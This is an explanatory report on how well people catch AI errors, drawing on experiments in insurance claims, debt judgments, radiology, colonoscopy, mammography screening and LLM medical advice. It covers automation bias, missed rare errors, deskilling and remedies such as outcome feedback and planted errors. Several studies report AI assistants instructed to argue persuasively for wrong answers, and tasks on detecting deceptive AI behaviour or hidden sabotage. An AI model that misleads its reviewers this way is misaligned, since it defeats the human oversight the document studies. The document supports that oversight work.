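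Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before the task seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. None of the direct comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant.

The 90% figure should be read with caution because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. Participants had to leave one of them out, and the AI gave them an easy way to choose. Their shortlist wasn't wrong whichever one they left out. The researchers also discarded 15% of the rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, which suggests that some people were hurrying.

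Still, the professionals in the European experiment also followed biased advice, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Someone who reviews one shortlist at a time has little chance of seeing a pattern spread over hundreds. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases.

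### How help changes a reviewer's own judgement

People may know the right answer when an AI is wrong, but lose that advantage once they see the AI's answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 questions covered facts, reasoning, bias and the detection of unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The researchers chose tasks that are difficult for AI. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human one.

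Shi and colleagues define two quantities:

opportunity = P(human right and AI wrong)

risk = P(human wrong and AI right)

Without help, people answered 62.5% of questions correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly. Only the person was right on 12.7% of questions (the opportunity), and only the model was right on 15.5% (the risk). Always replacing the model's answer with the human one would therefore have lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. In the cost model, the opportunity would then be p·d and the risk (1 − p)·f. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0%.

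The researchers then tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller tasks, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table compares people's accuracy with and without this help, separately for questions the model alone had answered correctly and those it hadn't. The last column is calculated from the other published figures.

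| Condition | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong | Questions the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Smaller tasks with Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed people's overall accuracy, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Accuracy fell 16 points on the third of questions that Sonnet got wrong and rose seven points on the two thirds it got right. An organisation that tested only overall accuracy would conclude that the tool made little difference, even though its reviewers had become much worse at catching the tool's errors.

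Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a lie-detection task and 16% of the time in a task about conversations. Picking at random from three answers would have been right a third of the time. The wrong answer was evidently persuasive even though nothing on the screen marked it as Sonnet's top answer.

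The comparison was observational, however. Shi and colleagues collected the data for each condition in a separate online study and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also classified questions by the answer each model gave on its own, which was not always the advice people saw. On some factual questions, the model working alone could search the web but the version helping people could not, so part of the fall may reflect poorer advice. In one of these factual tasks, overall accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions.

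Small details of such experiments can also reverse a result. In one dataset, the researchers' software initially discarded 25.8% of the answers from people working unassisted because they were formatted differently, but almost none from people working with Gemini. This error accounted for most of Gemini's apparent benefit in that dataset until the researchers corrected it.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had earlier tested a way of combining judgements that people and an AI had made separately. They collected answers to 1,886 questions from more than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of the human answers was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between them, which used the human answer when the AI was unsure, was right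 69.3% of the time.

This gain of 0.4 points is about four questions, and the experiment was far too small to distinguish it from chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. In the tasks about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than guessing. Shi and colleagues had much the same difficulty, although their study had more room for improvement. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI.

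Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they found no drop in accuracy where the AI was wrong, perhaps because people did so badly on these questions without help that their accuracy had less room to fall. In both experiments, people benefited mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers.

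### Recommendations that cite the file

Reviewers did better in an experiment where they could quickly check the AI's reasons. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in which the defendant has not responded and the court decides without hearing from them. Someone must still check that the creditor has met the legal requirements, for example that the claim is recent enough and that the sworn evidence supports the amount. They built an AI tool that recommends a finding on each requirement and links to the relevant passage in the court papers.

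After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Some of the students, chosen at random, had an AI tool. Those students were right on about 94% of requirements on average, compared with 88% for the students without the tool and 93% for the AI alone. They were also 25.9% faster than the students without it.

The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had judged correctly. The assisted students did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but the researchers did not show this advantage to be statistically significant.

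The benefit also varied with the kind of defect. Unaided students spotted 11 of the 18 cases in which the creditor asked for more than it was entitled to, and students with the tool spotted 17. Each group found three of the six cases with gaps in the record of who owned the debt. Worledge and colleagues suspect that AI help works best where a person can verify an answer faster than they could find it themselves. Checking a payment date against a highlighted line takes seconds, but deciding whether a conversation is deceptive may take as long with the AI's answer as without it.

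### Where people add value

Across these experiments, people made the most useful corrections when they had skill that the AI lacked, as in the bird experiment, or information that it lacked. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better on average when they were given contextual information unavailable to the AI, but not when they were given the AI's predictions. A claims adjuster who can phone the homeowner has a similar advantage over one who only reads the same file as the AI.

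People can also help when they are less accurate overall than the AI, if they make different mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, so a person was a more independent check on either model than the other model was. Xu and colleagues report that in one deception task, people noticed attempts to manipulate someone while the AI detected technical threats. In another, people recognised patterns familiar from everyday fraud while the AI found sabotage hidden in routine operations.

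Showing people the AI's answer first can make their own judgement less independent, which is why Berger and colleagues kept the human and AI judgements separate in their simulations. Another option is to divide the work in advance and give the AI only the parts it does clearly better than people. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled tried this, and the average result across those three was positive but too uncertain to show a benefit.

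### From the laboratory to work

The debt cases allow a rare comparison between reviewers in an experiment and a working court. Worledge and colleagues audited 92 requests for judgment that the Los Angeles court had granted, and found six with defects serious enough to require rejection. In the experiment, law students without AI rejected eight of 11 cases with such defects. Creditors made these errors, not an AI, but the task of finding them was much the same.

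The students were new to the work, whereas court staff often have months of experience. But the students had up to ten minutes for each case and an explicit checklist, while the court's attorneys have about four minutes on average and no standard checklist. Reviewers in experiments may therefore catch more errors than busier, better-qualified people do at work. On the other hand, people recruited online for an hour have little reason to care about the outcome, while employees may have to answer for their decisions and can learn from colleagues which mistakes the AI tends to make.

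Errors were also far more common in most of these experiments than in the insurance example. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time on the birds and hotel reviews and a third of the time in the tests by Shi and colleagues, and every grade the Greek teachers saw was wrong. Someone who encounters an error in every third or fourth case has good reason to keep looking. The insurer's reviewer, checking 96 claims a day with an error rate of 2%, would encounter about two errors a day.

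## Why do reviewers miss errors, and what helps?

A reviewer checking 96 claims is likely to miss a larger share of the errors if there are two than if there are 24. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

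### Rare errors and wandering attention

One explanation comes from signal detection theory, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, apply to decades of search experiments. The theory separates sensitivity (d′), how well someone can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion (c), how much evidence they want before they report one. In its simplest version,

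miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c − d′/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a reviewer whose sensitivity is 3. With a criterion of 0, she misses about 7% of errors and wrongly objects to about 7% of correct decisions. If her criterion rises to 1, she misses 31% and wrongly objects to only 0.6%. She can tell right from wrong as well as before, but she has come to expect that everything is fine. An employer who looked only at her wrong overrides would think that she had improved.

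People also give up a search sooner when they seldom find anything, and their attention drifts. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching concerned displays where little happens, and a queue of mostly correct claims is fairly similar. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). The cause of a miss matters because rest breaks may restore attention but will not change what a reviewer expects to find.

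Selective review may help because a reviewer who sees only the doubtful claims, about 14% of which are wrong in the insurance example, is less likely to stop expecting errors. The cost model did not include this effect.

### Anchoring and time pressure

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay near it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still got most of these cases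 wrong.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees an AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the AI's estimate has a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts made such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's help. The AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's first estimate.

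That can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, and the experts were more accurate overall with the AI. But Rosbach and colleagues found that inaccurate advice also overturned correct estimates, at a rate of about 7%.

The experts made half of their estimates under a time limit. The limit did not make them abandon correct estimates more often, but they relied more on the AI, and their final estimates were further off when it misled them. A manager who only counted mistakes, without measuring their size, would have missed this effect.

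### Nothing to check the AI against

People defer more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A claims adjuster who reads only the agents' summary has nothing to check it against, and she may never learn whether her decision was right. A customer whose valid claim she refused may give up, and an invalid claim she paid looks like any other closed file.

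Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how feedback affects people's trust in an AI assistant. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an assistant and then answered again. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue always for the right answer with some participants and always for a wrong one with others. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Among people who didn't get this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%.

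Even with feedback, an assistant's good record could mislead students. In the first experiment, with 123 students, some assistants gave correct advice four times and then argued for a false answer. They persuaded the student in 96% of these 24 conversations. Assistants that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of students on the last question, when about 40% would have switched by chance. These figures are probably higher than they would be in most workplaces, because the last question was one the student felt unsure about and the researchers had told the AI to be as persuasive as possible.

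### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on an AI for long enough may lose the ability to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. They compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

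Reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) warns that the two groups of patients differed and that it is unclear how the later patients came to have a colonoscopy without AI. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much they find. But one difference makes the result look stronger. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen. On the other hand, doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before.

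van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, offer a milder reading. Doctors may practise spotting polyps less because they are attending to other parts of the examination, and this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, and called for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine.

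A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
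|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after using the AI differed significantly from those before. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate decline, and six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often at the end. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a decline.

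The two studies measured different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. That would do little to help an organisation that relies on human oversight, because its reviewers use the AI every day and must notice a failure while they are still accustomed to its help.

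### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's could reduce anchoring, and earlier research suggested that it would help. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites studies in which people relied too much on computer marks showing possible lesions, especially when the marks appeared before rather than after they made a first decision.

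Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this remedy on an AI that was breaking down. In their study, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. All participants read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero in the last ten, where the sound did not match the picture on the screen.

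Judging first did not help. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so accuracy there is also the share of AI errors that reviewers caught, which was 52% for those who judged first and 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Results varied widely within each group, and the 13-point gap, taken alone, is only about 1.7 standard errors. The trial gives good reason to doubt that judging first helps, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

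The participants' own first answers did not get worse as the AI failed, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes.

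A hospital could still use those first answers. If somebody had compared them with the AI's, the growing disagreement would have revealed the fault, even though most participants never noticed it. Asking for an independent judgement may be worthwhile if the organisation records and monitors it, but much less so if the same person can then discard it unnoticed.

### A warning beside the answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an attempt to direct doctors' attention to the cases that needed it. In the trial, 72 doctors trained in using AI assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had introduced serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a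 benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light.

Doctors given these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases, so it does not show how many more of the errors they caught. Because the trial tested both nudges together, it cannot separate their effects.

The coloured light gave these doctors extra information about each answer as well as reminding them to be careful, because it was based on the average rating of three other AI models. It could fail when the models make the same mistakes, which Kim and colleagues found they often do. A green light beside a wrong answer might then make a doctor less careful than no light at all.

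### Feedback on past decisions

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this is partly because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. A typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten studies told participants the correct answers.

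On the same g scale as before, the benefit of working together was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its advice, the gap was wider, at −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, though the positive figure is uncertain. One reading is that explanations become useful once people have learned which ones to believe.

None of these studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so the ones that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Jones and colleagues did vary it, testing helpful and unhelpful assistants, each with and without feedback. Again, people distinguished good advisers from bad only when they learned the correct answers. Together, the two papers are fairly strong evidence that people learn how far to trust an AI from feedback.

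But feedback can make reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. Search experiments reviewed by Caruso and colleagues generally found that people missed more rare targets when they learned the result of every trial. Each confirmation that no target was present strengthened their expectation that the next trial wouldn't have one either. In a road-hazard task, people missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback. An insurer that told its reviewer 94 times a day that the AI had been right might make her worse at spotting the few times it was wrong.

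Feedback that focuses on misses may avoid this. In a mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues, participants who received feedback exaggerating how many cancers they had missed reported too many cancers instead of too few. Deceiving staff like this would be hard to justify, but an employer could show reviewers the errors they actually missed.

### Planted errors

Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which gives screeners something to find by inserting a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must have further training.

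Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, examined whether such tests also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of displays contained a T. The researchers then scattered 50 test displays among 250 real ones. Each test display contained a T, which the software pointed out afterwards. The tests helped students miss fewer of the real Ts, with hardly any more false alarms. Several other ideas had failed in earlier research, including showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

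In later experiments, the tests seemed to help by making targets feel more common, and the feedback alone did not explain the benefit. The main limitation was that when students had to look for both Ts and Os, the tests mostly helped them find whichever letter the tests contained more often. Eye tracking showed that people looked at shapes resembling the planted letter.

Companies could apply the same method to AI review, with some care. Suppose the insurer adds 500 claims with deliberate errors to the 10,000 that its reviewer checks. The share of wrong decisions in her queue rises from 2% to nearly 7%, and the extra reviews cost $2,000. Not counting the work of preparing the planted claims, the insurer recovers that cost if her catch rate on the 200 real errors rises by just over two percentage points. It could also use the planted errors to estimate her catch rate on errors of that kind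 to within about four percentage points. The insurer would have to withdraw the planted decisions before any reached a customer.

Reviewing claims is very different from finding letters on a screen, however, and the limitation could be serious. A reviewer who keeps finding planted arithmetic mistakes may get better at catching them without getting better at noticing a forged receipt. An organisation can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so reviewers could do well on every test and still miss a new kind of error.

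### When explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers

Reviewers may accept an AI's wrong answer because the explanation looks good, even though explanations are supposed to let them judge whether the answer is well founded. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

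*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease. They then saw an AI's answer with passages cited from its sources, judged whether the passages supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

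Much depended on whether a doctor thought that at least one citation supported the AI.

| Situation | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions, and the doctors decided what counted as support. Some may have judged a citation supportive because they were already inclined to agree with the AI. Still, the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most doctors saw support, compared with 65.8% of the others, so trusting a supported answer was usually reasonable. The wrong answers that seemed supported were hard to reject because they came with the same signs of reliability as the correct ones.

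Links to sources worked better in the debt cases that Worledge and colleagues studied, where the linked passage could often settle the question. In medicine, a textbook passage may be accurate but not apply to the patient.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

Feedback on outcomes ranks first among the remedies because both direct experiments and the reanalysis of earlier studies support it. The evidence is strongest where the AI is often wrong. When errors are rare, telling reviewers about every decision they got right could do harm, and employers would do better to focus feedback on the errors reviewers missed.

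Planted errors rank second. Separate research teams have shown that they reduce misses of rare targets, but in visual search rather than in checking an AI's reasoning. The nudges tested by Qazi and colleagues rank third. Their trial is more relevant than the search experiments because it involved doctors and faulty AI advice, but it is a single trial with a wide margin of error. If another trial confirms the result and counts the errors caught, nudges would rank higher.

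Having reviewers make their own judgment first ranks below these measures because a trial designed to show its value found no benefit. Explanations rank last as a safeguard on their own because they can make a wrong answer more convincing. They are more promising when reviewers also get feedback or can quickly check the answer against the source.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off to keep up unaided skills. The idea is plausible, but there is too little evidence to rank it against other remedies. Their letter does not test it, and the colonoscopy studies have not yet established how much skill would otherwise be lost.

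## How is AI supervised in medicine?

Most of the experiments described so far showed a reviewer an AI's answer and measured what she did with it. Breast-screening clinics in Sweden have instead used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Other doctors receive the AI's opinion and make the decision themselves, and in Utah some patients now get a prescription that no doctor has seen.

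### One reader or two

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the Swedish MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which software first gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

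Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. If standard screening takes exactly two readings per woman, then about 88% of the women in the AI group had a single reader.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening found, as a share of all cancers (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
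| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings are an important measure because they include the ones that radiologists missed, and they tend to be more aggressive. The AI group had 12% fewer of them, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the 18% upper limit fell just within that margin.

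The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is easy to misread. Screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, as calculated from the published figures, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, or it may mean treating some women for cancers that would never have harmed them. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

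### Why the Swedish division worked

The Swedish clinics also used selective review, but their minimum level of human review was much higher than that of the insurer in the earlier example, where nobody looks at a claim if the AI is confidently wrong. When the screening software gave a low score to a mammogram that showed a cancer, one radiologist trained to read mammograms still examined it, but a second did not.

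The clinics could also find out how many cancers they had missed. A cancer that a radiologist overlooks usually grows until somebody diagnoses it, so the researchers waited two years and counted the missed cancers that had since been diagnosed. Few organisations that use AI can measure their misses this clearly.

Removing the high-risk mammograms could have caused the trial's single readers to miss more cancers, because it left them even fewer to find and people miss targets more often when targets are rare. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings suggests that any such effect was small or that the software's marks offset it. The researchers tested the risk scores and the marks together, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

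Clinics with enough radiologists can use AI as an extra check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so the human and AI judgements were independent. Mammograms with a high AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This worked better than ordinary double reading but did not reduce the radiologists' reading workload.

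### When the radiologist sees the AI's prediction

Radiologists have a harder task when they must combine the AI's opinion with their own. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, some chest X-rays came with an AI's estimate of the probability that a condition was present. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

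The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not help them on average. The radiologists did use the predictions, which narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. The predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent and did harm when they were uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist updates her estimate:

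log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(her own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only what the AI's prediction adds to what she has already seen.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the AI's prediction is eight times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if the patient doesn't. If the prediction is based on entirely new evidence, her estimate should rise to 67%. If it is based only on the shadow she already saw, her estimate should stay at 20%. According to the model, her estimate rises to 34% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

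Researchers calculated that the best way to assign X-rays was to give most to either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen its prediction, and few to a radiologist who had. The version of this design with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 a patient in radiologists' time, compared with having unaided radiologists read every X-ray. Seeing the AI's predictions slowed radiologists by about 4%.

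This fits the Swedish results better than it may seem to, since in both studies the AI helped decide which cases needed more human attention. The experiment is a limited guide to current practice because it used an academic algorithm published in 2019 and the radiologists saw only 50 practice examples before they began. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should see the AI's prediction in many more cases. The case for separating the work of radiologists and AI therefore depends on how hard it is to teach radiologists to combine the evidence.

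### When the advice is wrong

Before their trial of warning lights, Qazi and colleagues measured how much harm wrong advice does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

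Doctors with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with sound ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, first-choice accuracy in those cases fell by about 29 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

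The trial had no group working without AI. It therefore measures how much worse participants did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether a hospital would do better to switch the AI off.

Other doctors have resisted bad AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which laypeople's diagnostic accuracy fell by about 21% when an AI fluently explained a wrong answer, while physicians' accuracy held steady. This suggests that medical expertise can protect against a persuasive mistake, but the Pakistani result is a reason not to rely on expertise or a short course in AI.

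Doctors may also fail to learn from their own patients that an AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but both groups responded identically. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

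In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
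| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors withheld an effective drug from many patients because of a meaningless label, and they came to believe that an ineffective drug worked. How reliable they thought the AI was had no detectable effect on how often they gave the drug.

The first remedy for missed errors was feedback on outcomes, and these doctors received it for every patient. But a doctor can't judge from a single recovery whether the label was right. She has to compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients in each group, and because these doctors followed the labels, they had little evidence for that comparison. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. A hospital that wants its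 doctors to notice a faulty classification should do the comparison for them.

In this artificial task, the doctors knew nothing about the disease or the patients except the label, so it was reasonable to start by trusting it. Vinas and colleagues accept that some of the deference may have been sensible. In a real clinic, a patient's history would give a doctor other reasons to doubt the label.

### When doctors ignore good advice

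Doctors can also make mistakes by disregarding an AI that is right. Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, people distrusted and overrode an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate than they were. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

The trials of AI advice show signs of this too. In Pakistan, the doctors who had error-free recommendations available for every case still got the first-choice diagnosis wrong in nearly one case in ten. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and most would have been more accurate if they had copied its answer.

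Radiologists who simply copied the AI's predictions would still waste their own knowledge. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own judgements scored 0.88.

The same department, or even the same doctor, can both underuse and overuse AI. A hospital therefore needs to count both the wrong recommendations its doctors accept and the recommendations they override. Counting only accepted errors will encourage doctors to ignore the AI, while counting only overrides will encourage them to defer to it.

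### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has allowed two companies' AI systems to issue prescriptions, with doctors gradually becoming less involved. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax certain rules for a company, usually in exchange for safeguards and reports. In January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first pilot, in which the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for chronic conditions.

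The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how an AI system renews prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks a prescription database for more recent changes, then asks about side effects, other medicines and new illnesses. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, it goes straight to the pharmacy. The AI can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, from a list of 192 medicines that includes no controlled substances. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

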